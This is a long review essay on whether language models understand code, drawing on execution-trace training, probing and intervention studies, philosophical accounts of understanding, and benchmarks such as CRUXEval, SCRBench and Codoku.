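In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried to improve prediction by training a model, the Code World Model, on what programs do as well as on their source code. They recorded the runs of more than 120 million Python functions, with the values of the local variables after each line, and trained the model to predict these traces. For `mean_positive`, it would write out each line as it runs, followed by the new values of `total` and `count`. The finished model scored 94.3% on CRUXEval's output task when it reasoned in ordinary language and 87.7% when it wrote out a trace.

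In smaller versions of the model, adding the traces to the training data raised the score on CRUXEval's output task from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, the share of bugs the model repaired barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%.

This is roughly what we would expect from the interpreter argument, since a system can get much better at running code without getting better at finding what is wrong with it. But this is one comparison between small models, and repairing real software involves other difficulties, such as finding the right file. An agent working on SWE-bench can also run the code, so it has less need to predict the output.

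The trace-trained model makes mistakes that no interpreter would. Rahmani (2026) found in *Debugging code world models* that text strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of the model's wrong answers. When functions were nested five deep, the model made no mistakes with numbers, lists and other non-text data, but it got only 25% of the string problems right. Rahmani attributes this to the way the tokenizer divides text. The characters "-." form one token when they stand alone, but the tokenizer divides "a-.-.b" so that this token never appears. A model asked to split the text at "-." may then fail to find it.

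The model also failed on long sequences of assignments, usually because it miscopied the next line of the program. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model's predictions of the variables were still 90% accurate after 128 steps. It seems odd to describe either failure as a misunderstanding of what Python does, since a person who applied every rule correctly but kept misreading the page would make similar mistakes.

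### Questions that a run can't settle

If the ability to answer general questions separates understanding from execution, we should test models on such questions directly. One example is whether a program ever stops. Running the program may not answer this, because a program still running after an hour might stop a minute later, and a function that stops for every input we try might run forever on another.

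Copet and colleagues assembled 230 small Python programs, half of which always stop. To claim that a program could run forever, a model had to supply an input that made it do so. Answering "it stops" every time would score 50%. With reasoning, the Code World Model scored about 94%, but so did Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size, so training on execution traces gave no visible advantage here. Without reasoning, the Code World Model scored 37%. The programs were small and self-contained, so the result may not carry over to large software, but it does show that models can answer questions that an interpreter can't.

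Coding agents can run any complete program, so they need a different kind of test. *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives them incomplete programs. Each puzzle is a Python function with missing variable names, numbers and operators. The agent has to fill the gaps so that the function returns a given value and takes a given route through the code.

In the small demonstration puzzle, the inputs are a = 10 and b = 20, the function must return 1,050, and the agent has the number 500 to use once and 0 to use twice. The last line returns a + 2b + c, where c is minus one of the supplied numbers. An earlier line adds another of the supplied numbers to one of the variables. The puzzle can be solved by reasoning backwards from the required result to what would produce it. Without any addition, a + 2b is 50, so the agent needs another 1,000. It can only get this by adding 500 to b, which the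 last line doubles, and setting c to 0.

A computer could try all 16,200 possible fillings of the demonstration puzzle, six of which work. The full-sized puzzles have far more possible fillings. Li and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents that could use any tool and check their answers. The models solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles, and the best of them solved 54% of the large ones.

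A solved puzzle doesn't show that the agent filled every gap by reasoning, because agents could run candidate programs and write their own search programs. But to write a search program, an agent has to decide what to search for and which possibilities to rule out, and it can't learn that by running the unfinished function.

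## Do models represent what a program does, or only what code looks like?

A model's score on a prediction test doesn't show how the model reached its answers. It might keep track of `total` and `count` as it processes `mean_positive`, or it might only have learned which numbers tend to follow which pieces of code. Some researchers have argued that a system trained only on text could never keep track of a program's variables.

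### Learning Java without the outputs

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, base this argument on a distinction between form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to get across in conversation. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function it computes from inputs to outputs.

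Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers publish their work. The model can be of any type and can train for any length of time, but it never sees a compiler or a sample input or output. Then someone asks it to execute a program. Their point is that this test is unfair because, in their view, the text of a program contains no information about how to run it, so more text wouldn't help.

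They make the same argument about English, where a critic might reply that words refer to things through the history of their use, whatever the model has seen. This reply matters less for Java, because they define a program's meaning as just its behaviour.

One of the argument's two assumptions is that the training text shows nothing of what programs do when they run. Real collections of code break this assumption because they include unit tests, which check that other code gives the expected result. A test for our function might contain the line `assert mean_positive([4, 6]) == 5`. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn something of Java's meaning from such tests, but only if its developers had given it the ability to recognise and interpret them. Many current models differ even more from the one in the argument. Some have trained on recorded runs, and *Towards a Neural Debugger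 for Python* (2026) describes models that learn to predict the state a program will reach after a debugger command, such as stepping into a function.

Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, found evidence against the other assumption, that code without outputs carries no information about what it computes. They hid a comparison operator in code and asked models to fill it in. In one example, a function called `isEqual` returned true if `a == b` and false otherwise. When the researchers swapped the two branches, the correct operator became `!=`, and the model supplied it. It had learned from code as people normally write it, without information about outputs. Renaming local variables lowered accuracy by no more than about 4%.

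Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to programmers writing for other programmers. There is often one natural way to write a given computation, so patterns in the text reflect what the code does. The result shows that text alone is more informative than Bender and Koller suppose. It doesn't refute the Java thought experiment, because choosing between a few operators is much easier than executing a program, and the name `isEqual` was a strong hint.

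### What assertions can reveal

How much could a model learn from unit tests if it had as many as it wanted? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical problem. Their ideal learner can question an oracle, a source that always answers correctly. It can ask whether two expressions *e* and *e*′ have the same value in a context κ, where the context is the surrounding code:

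A(*e*, *e*′ | κ) = 1 if *e* and *e*′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

The learner has to turn each expression into a representation using a finite number of queries to the oracle. A second program, which has no access to the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and has to decide whether the expressions are equal in that context. If it is always right, the learner has "emulated" the language. The same learner must work for every language in a given class, without being told in advance which one it has been given.

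Merrill and colleagues prove that this is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as 2 + 6 does in arithmetic. They call this property strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, stops at the first one that the oracle identifies as equal to *e*, and uses that string's position to represent *e*. Expressions with the same value therefore get the same number. The procedure always finishes, but it is too slow to be practical.

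Python isn't strongly transparent, since `count` in `mean_positive` is 0 at one point and 3 at another. Merrill and colleagues' second theorem is that emulation can be impossible for languages without strong transparency. They construct a family of languages based on Python that differ only in a constant M, which is either some whole number or infinity. Programs in these languages define a function `leq()` that returns whether n < M, for a number n written in the program. Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000, and `leq()` returned true every time. M could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case `leq()` returns false when n is 1,001. The same problem arises whatever the largest n the learner has tried, because M could be the next whole number.

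The theorem depends on counting a single wrong answer about any program in an infinite set as failure. The learner also has to stop after finitely many questions and can't know M beforehand. Merrill and colleagues note that anyone who knew Python and M could run all these programs, and that if n had an upper limit, the learner could quickly learn all it needed about M by repeatedly halving the range.

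So the theorem shows only that finitely many examples can't rule out every rival language that agrees with them so far, not that nobody can learn Python from assertions. The same limit applies to people. A programmer who learned Python from examples can't exclude a version in which `<` behaves differently beyond some enormous number, but we don't conclude that she fails to understand Python. The difficulty may still be real in practice. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested actual language models and found that they became substantially worse at emulating meaning when the language wasn't transparent.

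### A robot that the model never sees move

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked inside a model to see what it had learned from inputs and outputs. They used Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid with obstacles. Their version has five operations, which move the robot forward, turn it left, turn it right, put down a marker and pick one up.

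The training data came from 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations, each run on five grids. Each example listed the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program, but left out the intermediate grids after each operation. A model with 350 million parameters was trained from scratch on this text, only to predict the next token. Given 10,000 new sets of grids, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of them.

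The model improved unevenly. For the first half of training it wrote repetitive programs, and at one point it produced nine "pick up marker" operations whatever the grids showed. Its programs then became varied, but the share of correct ones rose only from 10% to 25%. In the last quarter of training, the variety stayed about the same and the share of correct programs rose above 90%.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the model represented the robot's state while writing a program. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the model's activations after each operation which way the robot was facing, where it was relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A two-layer probe averaged 82.3% on these predictions, and in the second half of training, the probes' scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

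One objection is that the activations may contain only the starting grid and a list of the operations so far. Since the researchers trained the probe on the robot's actual states, the probe could have learned to compute those states from the grid and the list, even if the model doesn't compute them.

To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations mean. In one version they swapped left and right turns. In a more drastic one they reassigned all five operations, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They reran the model's programs under the new rules to get new sequences of states, then trained new probes to find those states in the old activations. If the activations encoded only a list of operations, a probe should learn the new rules about as easily as the original ones.

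| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the changed meanings, which supports the view that the activations contain information about the robot's real state. The high scores with left and right swapped don't count against this view, because a probe that can extract the real path can mostly get the swapped one by mirroring it. But the two-layer probe did only slightly worse with the changed meanings, so a probe with enough capacity can evidently compute much of the state itself instead of reading it from the activations.

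Jin and Rinard also claim, on weaker evidence, that the model represents states it hasn't reached yet. The two-layer probe scored 77.3% at predicting the state two operations ahead, only slightly better than the 75.6% from assuming that nothing will change. That assumption did better than the probe at one operation ahead, by 83.9% to 79.2%, although it had the advantage of starting from the robot's exact current state.

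The experiment is good evidence against the claim that a learner needs a special ability to interpret unit tests, because this model was trained only to predict the next token. It doesn't answer the Java thought experiment, since the training text included inputs and outputs. The programs were also very simple, with no loops and no `if`, so the bug in `mean_positive` couldn't occur in them. And a probe can find information that the model never uses.

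### Copying a value from one run into another

Researchers have to change what a probe finds in a model, and see what happens, to learn whether the model uses it. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares one way of doing this, the interchange intervention, to copying a variable's value from one paused run of a program into another, much as Zeller did with the compiler. If the run that receives the value then gives the other run's output, the variable controls the output. In a language model, researchers copy activations instead. The intervention also tests the condition that Geiger and colleagues set for a program's description to be true of a machine.

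Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used such interventions on a small model that they had trained to look up the values of variables. A shortened version of one of its programs might look like this:

```text
k = 2
j = k
b = j
w = j
#w:
```

At the last line, the model has to give the value of `w`. To do so, it has to go from `w` to `j`, from `j` to `k`, and from `k` to 2, while ignoring `b`. The real programs had 17 lines, with chains of up to four steps and other chains as distractions. The trained model got over 99.9% of new programs right.

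In the example, the researchers would run the model again with `k = 7` and copy the activations at one layer and one token into the first run. If the model now answers 7, the value was passing through that place. Wu and colleagues used this method and found that values usually moved through the middle layers from one assignment in the chain to the next. One attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, took part in both the second and third steps, so the model seems to reuse some components across steps.

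They also found two small sets of directions in the activations, one for numbers and one for variable names. When they swapped only the part of the activations along the number directions, the model's answer changed as predicted 92.17% of the time, compared with 87.08% for the name directions. So this model represents which value belongs to which variable, and its answers depend on that representation.

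Early in training, the model had learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right 12% of the time. It then learned a shortcut: answering with the number on the first or second line. This raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains tended to start there. It later learned to follow the chain, but it kept the first-line shortcut. When the answer was on the first line and took more than one step to reach, the finished model often carried the number straight to the end of the program without following the chain.

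Wu and colleagues' model also didn't seem to keep a complete record of the program's state, only what it needed to answer the question. Programmers sensibly do the same when they follow only the code that affects a value they care about. But the model learned only to look up digits, so it shows what such networks can learn and is no evidence of what Claude or GPT does with a Python function.

### Features and roles in larger models

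Large models are harder to study because nobody knows in advance which internal variables to look for. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many components called features, only a few of which are active at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reviews work by Templeton and colleagues, who found millions of features in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, including some that corresponded to properties of code.

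The review's main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which reached its strongest activity only when the text or image concerned that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. So the feature affected what the model wrote, rather than just correlating with the topic. The review also includes a study by Tarng and colleagues of a feature for eyes. It is active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in a typed smiley, and for lines of SVG, a language for describing images, that draw eyes. Those lines of code look nothing like the word "eye" and are connected to it by what they draw when a computer runs them.

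Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked for something closer to program state. Jorma Sajaniemi, a psychologist of programming, had sorted variables into eleven roles by how they behave during a run. In `mean_positive`, `total` is a "gatherer", which accumulates the effect of individual values, and `count` is a "stepper", which goes through values predictable from the start. Vasson and colleagues trained linear probes on five openly available models to tell variables with a given role from similar variables without it. The probes averaged 0.90 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50, and did only slightly worse when the variables were given neutral names.

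The researchers then edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of cases, compared with 75% for a classifier that saw only the text. But when the probes were used to classify whether the role was present, they still labeled about 70% of the edited programs as having it, because the edits often lowered the score too little to change the label.

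Interventions worked less well. Vasson and colleagues pushed activations towards a role while the model was writing code. In one selected case, this turned an unfinished function into a working search for the most frequent item. In another, it changed a correct test for whether one string contains another into a test for whether they are equal, which broke the program. Overall, these pushes did not clearly produce more programs that both changed role and passed their tests than random pushes did. The model may still use roles, because the researchers may have pushed in the wrong direction or too hard. But the evidence for roles is much weaker than the evidence for variables in Wu and colleagues' small model.

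Even a perfect representation of roles might not include the bug. On a plain reading, `count` steps through 0, 1, 2 both before and after the repair, and only the timing changes.

For the 3.33, the values themselves matter, and the results for real code are disappointing. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that probes for a variable's final value in real Python programs, tested on four code models, did about as well as picking at random from the values already visible in the prompt. In artificial tasks, supplying the model with the wrong content had made its answers worse in all 18 runs, as one would expect if the model was using that content. On real programs, even the wrong content improved the answers. So these experiments don't show whether the model had worked out the value or only had the prompt's numbers available.

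In the faulty version of `mean_positive`, `count` always equals the number of list items processed so far, so a probe that predicted `count` perfectly might have found a representation of the position in the list. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend distinguishing the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing (such as a direction in the activations), from its content, which is what that state represents. Finding a vehicle doesn't establish what it represents. To tell which of the two the probe had found, one would also have to use the repaired function, where the position after -2 is 2 but `count` is 1.

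The evidence from large models is mixed. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that linear probes find representations of programs in models trained as coding agents, but probes alone can't show whether or how the agents use them. Large models clearly represent more than the surface text of code. It is less clear that they accurately track the values of a program's variables, and a model that writes out its reasoning has less need to track them internally.

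### Concepts, facts and principles

Suppose that a model does have such representations. *Mechanistic Indicators* starts from the idea that understanding means seeing how things are connected, and distinguishes three levels of it. Each depends on a different kind of internal organisation:

| Level | What the model has | What it might be in code |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | A feature that connects the different ways in which one thing can appear | A feature for adding to a variable, whether the code has `count += 1` or `count = count + 1` |
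| State-of-the-world understanding | Connections between features that record particular facts, and that it updates as things change | `count` is now 3 |
| Principled understanding | A compact mechanism that replaces many separate facts with a rule | A mechanism that works out `count` for any list |

In their paper, Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the levels mostly with examples from outside programming, so the last column is only a suggestion. The Karel model is a candidate for the second level because its activations seem to track the robot. Wu and colleagues' model is a candidate for the third because it can follow chains of assignments in programs that were not in its training data.

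Beckmann and Queloz think a model that reaches a higher level still keeps the lower mechanisms. Several mechanisms may work on the same input at once, so Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism is responsible for a given task in a given model, rather than how far language models in general have progressed.

The first-line shortcut is a clear case of this. It also complicates the usual account of grokking, in which a network loses what it memorised when it learns a general solution. Wu and colleagues' network kept its shortcut and learned a general mechanism on top of it, which overrides the shortcut where necessary.

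A model could treat `mean_positive` in the same way. One mechanism might follow the loop, while another uses the function's name and averages the positive numbers. Both give 5 for [4, 6], so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. For [4, -2, 6], the first gives 3.33 and the second gives 5. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) studies such conflicts by copying activations between runs on code whose cues disagree. It also repeats a warning from earlier work that this kind of experiment can show that an activation contributed to an answer in that set-up, but can't show the model's whole algorithm.

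Even if a model has a mechanism for working out what a program does, users can't rely on it when a shortcut, such as going by the names in the code, determines the answer first. Still, it seems too strict to say that such a model has no understanding. Experienced programmers also go by names most of the time, and check the code itself only when something looks odd.

### Tacit knowledge of how code works

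The knowledge-of-causes account requires a model to know things, and it isn't obvious that a pattern of activations can be knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that it can be tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Tacit knowledge of a rule lies between two other cases. A system with explicit knowledge has the rule written down somewhere and consults it. A system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as the rule says, but perhaps for unrelated reasons. Davies sets three conditions for the case in between:

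- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity*: when several inputs follow a common pattern of meaning, a single internal mechanism handles all of them.
- *Syntactic structure*: those inputs share a property inside the system, and that property is what engages the mechanism.

Davies believed that neural networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. A network's activations for "coffee" differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases share no property that could engage the same mechanism. Budding replies that the activations don't need to be identical. Language models give words with similar meanings similar vectors, and that similarity may be enough to engage the same mechanism.

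As evidence for causal systematicity, Budding relies on an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who altered the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to other ways of asking about the tower without affecting unrelated facts. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, changing one should have left the others as they were. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits didn't always carry over, and they sometimes affected other facts. A later study by Hase and colleagues also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the original experiment may not have located the mechanism.

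Wu and colleagues' model fits Davies's conditions fairly well. The attention head that serves two different steps of the chain looks like a common mechanism, and changing the number directions has the expected effect across many programs. The first-line shortcut is an exception, because the model uses different mechanisms for programs of the same kind depending on where the answer is. The model's tacit knowledge of assignment would then be real but incomplete.

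Some philosophers would not call any of this knowledge. People can follow a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it, and often without being aware of it. Gareth Evans also pointed out that the states behind this ability are used for only one kind of task, such as forming sentences, whereas a belief can be used in many kinds of reasoning and action. Budding leaves this dispute aside and claims only that tacit knowledge explains behaviour.

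Evans's point matters for code. Tacit knowledge of what `+=` does, or of how indentation works, would be a good basis for linguistic understanding of Python, much as a native speaker's tacit grammar is for English. But understanding why `mean_positive` returned 3.33 requires applying those rules to diagnose the bug. A model that could use its knowledge of `+=` only to produce the next value would know less about the bug than the support assistant that repeats an engineer's note.

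### Is tracking a value the same as seeing why?

Even if a model represents what a program does, it is hard to conclude from this that the model understands the program. The values a Python interpreter stores for `total` and `count` would get perfect scores on every test that researchers have applied to the states inside language models, yet hardly anyone thinks the interpreter understands code.

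So a causally active representation of state doesn't by itself amount to understanding why the program reached that state. The trace records that `count` was 3 at the end, but not that it was 3 because the line also ran for -2, or that it would have been 2 if the line had been inside the `if`. Someone could know every value in the trace without knowing what the result depends on.

If a model's internal count drives its answer, then the model contains the dependence of the output on the count, in the mechanism that updates the values. But it can contain this dependence without grasping it, just as a clock's gears make the hour hand depend on the minute hand without the clock knowing that they do.

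This reply is incomplete, because a programmer's grasp of the loop must also consist in some mechanism in her brain. The difference must be in what else the mechanism can do. She can use the same representation of the loop to predict an output, find a fault, judge a repair and explain it to a colleague. Wilkenfeld's account similarly requires that a system be able to alter its representation for its own purposes, but in the experiments so far, the researchers altered it. The Karel model goes a little further than an interpreter, because it starts from the grids it has to produce and chooses operations that lead to them, but it can use its representation of the robot only to write short programs.

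None of this is a problem on the predictive account. Internal state is just a good reason to expect a model's predictions to stay correct on new lists, where a shortcut would fail. On the explanatory-grasp account, internal state is at most one part of understanding.

For `mean_positive`, another ingredient would be keeping track of two numbers, the value of `count` and the number of positives so far. Anyone who finds the bug by following the run has to do this. The run goes wrong at -2, when `count` becomes 2 although only one positive has appeared. The interpreter stores only `count`. None of the experiments described here looked for both numbers inside a language model. If researchers found them, changed the model's representation of the number of positives from 1 to 2, and the model then stopped blaming the `count` line, they would have shown that the model uses a representation of the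 program's state to diagnose the bug.

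## Can models explain and vary a program as well as run it?

Someone who understands `mean_positive` should be able to explain the 3.33 to a colleague, find a list that makes the error worse, and predict what a change to the code would do, as well as work out its output. Researchers can test a model for these other abilities without reading its activations. On the predictive account, understanding doesn't require most of them. On Hills's account, understanding why largely consists of them. A model that ran programs perfectly but failed such tests would therefore understand on the predictive account but not on Hills's.

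### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving one kind of problem. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala grade how well someone understands an algorithm by what they can do with it. They borrow Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding something means having a representation of it that one can manipulate, and they propose five levels of understanding. One of their two examples is the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers. It divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the GCD is 3, the last remainder before 0.

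The questions in the middle column are theirs, and the last column adds counterparts for `mean_positive`.

| Level | Euclidean algorithm | `mean_positive` |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execute it | What is the GCD of 24 and 15? | What does it return for [4, 6]? |
| 2. Show the steps | Find the GCD of 462 and 948, showing each step | Give `total` and `count` after each number in [4, -2, 6] |
| 3. Write it down | Write a function for the GCD of any two integers | Write another function that behaves the same way |
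| 4. Give an example or explanation | Which whole number below 55 needs the most steps when paired with 55? | Find a list for which the result is half what it should be |
| 5. Reason about changes | If x is greater than y, do 2x and y always need more divisions than x and y? | Would changing `x > 0` to `x >= 0` ever change the result? |

The answer at level 4 is 34, because 34 and 55 are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it, and such pairs shrink as slowly as possible under repeated division. The answer at level 5 is no, because 3 and 2 need two divisions but 6 and 2 need only one.

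For `mean_positive`, the list [4, -2] works at level 4 because the function returns 2 instead of 4. The edit at level 5 never changes the result, because adding a zero leaves `total` unchanged and the count line does not depend on the test. After the repair, the edit would change the result for [4, 0], giving 2 instead of 4.

Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could pass the first three levels. The last two are closer to what Hills requires, and to the general what-if questions that you can't answer by running the program once. Each also has a version in ordinary language, such as explaining the algorithm to a student who struggles with remainders.

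They tried the scale on 34 students from algorithms courses. Each student answered five questions on either the Euclidean algorithm or the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network, such as water through pipes of limited capacity. The analysis excluded students who said they didn't understand their algorithm or who answered fewer than half the questions. That left 23, including 10 doctoral students. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o took randomised versions of the same tests.

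The students' scores fell steadily from the first question to the last, and the doctoral students did clearly better than the undergraduates only on the last two. We would expect this if the levels track depth of understanding. GPT-4 came close to the doctoral students overall but did worse at level 5. All three models were better at writing code than at carrying out the algorithm, while the opposite was true of the students. So when a person succeeds at a level, we can infer competence at the levels below it, but that inference may not hold for a model.

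The Ford–Fulkerson algorithm repeatedly finds an "augmenting path", a route with spare capacity, and sends as much as possible along it. One question was to draw a network on which it would do this exactly six times. The easy answer is six separate routes side by side. Six of the nine students gave that answer, and the other three didn't try. GPT never produced a network that worked, and the ones Reid and Vempala reviewed allowed at most five paths. The students could probably see that side-by-side routes would work without running the algorithm in their heads, which is the kind of recognition without exact calculation that de Regt and Dieks describe.

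GPT-4 also tried to disprove a true statement about GCDs by searching for a counterexample. It found that each attempt failed and tried another, until sometimes its answer turned into nonsense. It could check individual examples but didn't explain why no counterexample exists.

These scores are out of date because the models are several generations old. The sample was also small, and the students may have been tired. More recent agents have solved many of the Codoku puzzles, which also require working back from a result to something that would produce it. A newer and much larger test exists for level 5, which includes deciding whether two versions of a program always give the same output.

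### Noticing a difference and knowing what made it

*SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) makes between one and five small edits to each of 418 short Python programs. Some edits preserve the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Others change it, such as swapping plus and minus, but no program receives more than one of these. The models must say whether the original and edited programs behave the same and, if they don't, which edit is responsible.

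| Model | Do they behave the same? | Which edit is responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% |

Mistral's model detects differences between programs nearly as well as the best model, but it can name the edit responsible in only about half the cases. On the knowledge-of-causes account, it often detects a difference without knowledge of its cause. A test that asked only the yes-or-no question would have missed this. Such a test can also hide bias. GPT-4.1-nano recognised 99% of the pairs that differ but only 12% of the pairs that don't, mainly because it answered "no" to most pairs.

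The two strongest models tested do well on both questions, and neither was the best available in 2026. Their success on the second question is good evidence that they can identify a cause, but weak evidence that they understand how it produces its effect. The models receive a list of the nine kinds of edit, and four of those kinds are always the cause when they appear. A model could notice that a plus has become a minus and name that edit without working out what it does to the output.

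The gap between Qwen3-235B's accuracy at predicting and at diagnosing was much larger without written reasoning than with it. Without written reasoning, the model still answered the yes-or-no question correctly 88% of the time, but it named the right edit only 44% of the time. With five edits, it named the right one 18% of the time without written reasoning and 91% of the time with it.

In a third task, the models had to list all the edits in order. The best model did this for 39% of the pairs, and no model did it for more than about 1% of the pairs with five edits. This task is harder, but it has less to do with understanding, because a programmer can understand two versions of a function without being able to reconstruct how someone turned one into the other.

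### Right answers with wrong explanations

Models sometimes predict a program's output correctly but explain it incorrectly. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, gave nine models 479 programs from programming contests, each with one input. The models had to predict the output and explain their reasoning, and could try again up to five times if the answer was wrong. Experts then judged the reasoning behind every correct answer without knowing which model had written it.

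The headline result is that models trained for code reached correct answers through flawed reasoning in 10% to 50% of cases. The detailed figures vary more than that:

| Model | Correct answers | Share of those with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

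Lucky answers were common among the weaker models and almost absent from the strongest two. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 may have seen the contest problems in training, but memorising an answer wouldn't by itself enable a model to describe the program's run correctly.

The experts also seem to have judged the explanations generously. In one published example, a function counts the whole numbers in the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, of which there are seven. Llama 3.2 first answered 8. When told this was wrong, it answered 7, but its explanation listed only six numbers, 1 and 2 in the first range and 5, 6, 7 and 8 in the second. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska nevertheless present this as sound reasoning. They do the same with an example in which GraniteCode answered "True" and, when told this was wrong, switched to "False", the only other option. GraniteCode also gave the first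 letters of "an" and "apple" as "an". If the other judgements were similarly generous, the weaker models' explanations were worse than the figures suggest.

On the predictive account, a correct output still counts in the model's favour when its explanation is mistaken, though one output is little evidence by itself. On Hills's account, the mistaken explanation counts against the model, because someone who says that a loop ran once when it never ran can't explain the result. But a model may reach an answer in one way and describe another, so a faulty explanation shows that the model failed to explain the answer, not that the process behind the answer was faulty.

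### The same program in other words

A model that understands what a program does should presumably give the same answer when someone rewrites the program without changing its behaviour. In a second experiment, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made five such rewrites. Applied to `mean_positive`, they would give `total` a meaningless name, change `x > 0` to `0 < x`, negate the condition and swap its two branches (if it had an `else`), use a `while` loop, and "unroll" the loop by copying its last pass or two below it.

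| Contest programs | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Variables renamed | 98.5% | 68.1% |
| Comparisons mirrored | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| Branches exchanged | 78.3% | 71.4% |
| `for` loops turned into `while` loops | 72.4% | 55.3% |
| Loops unrolled | 29.0% | 29.6% |

Models with near-perfect scores lost up to 70 points, more than most weaker models did. The paper concludes that the models have "a fundamental lack of true semantic understanding", and that neither larger models nor more code will fix it.

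The largest drops probably don't mean this. Loop unrolling, for example, only works on programs with a suitable loop. The tables report the share of distinct programs that each model got right, but not how many programs each rewrite applied to. If the researchers divided by all the programs, including those that couldn't be rewritten, the score would fall even for a model that answered every rewritten program correctly.

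The scores fit that explanation well. After unrolling, each of the nine models kept between 24% and 33% of its original score, whether it had started at 33% or at 100%. We would expect this if roughly three in ten programs had a loop to unroll and the models did about as well on those programs as before. It would also explain why the best models lost the most points, since the same proportional drop removes more points from a higher score. If unrolling had made the programs harder for the models, it would be odd for the weakest and strongest to lose almost the same proportion of their scores.

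Independent evidence suggests that some rewrites apply to few programs. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) made similar rewrites to two collections of short problems. They obtained 724 pairs of programs with renamed variables, but only 103 with exchanged branches.

This remains an inference about how Orvalho and Kwiatkowska calculated their scores, and it doesn't explain every result. Almost every program has a variable to rename, so Gemini 3's fall from 100% to 68% under renaming needs another explanation. Renaming adds no lines, so longer code isn't a good explanation. The prompt limited explanations to 1,000 tokens and each exchange to five minutes, and the paper specifies no reasoning setting. Those limits might matter for long programs, but unrolling adds only a few lines, so length is unlikely to explain a fall of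 70 points either.

The set-up mattered. In one study, before any rewriting, Gemini 3 correctly predicted 77% of the outputs in CRUXEval, the collection of short functions that earlier tests used. In Spiess and colleagues' study, which used the default settings, Gemini 3 Pro got 99% of them right. Its score fell to 96% when they swapped branches, converted loops or added code that never runs, and to 98% when they used out-of-place variable names. The 22-point gap between the two studies is larger than any effect that rewriting had on Gemini in Spiess and colleagues' study.

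GPT-5.2 did worse in that study, with its score falling from 99% to about 76% under both kinds of rewriting. But the score fell about as far when the researchers changed only the inputs or only the instructions, so the model may have been sensitive to any change from the published test rather than to how a program is written.

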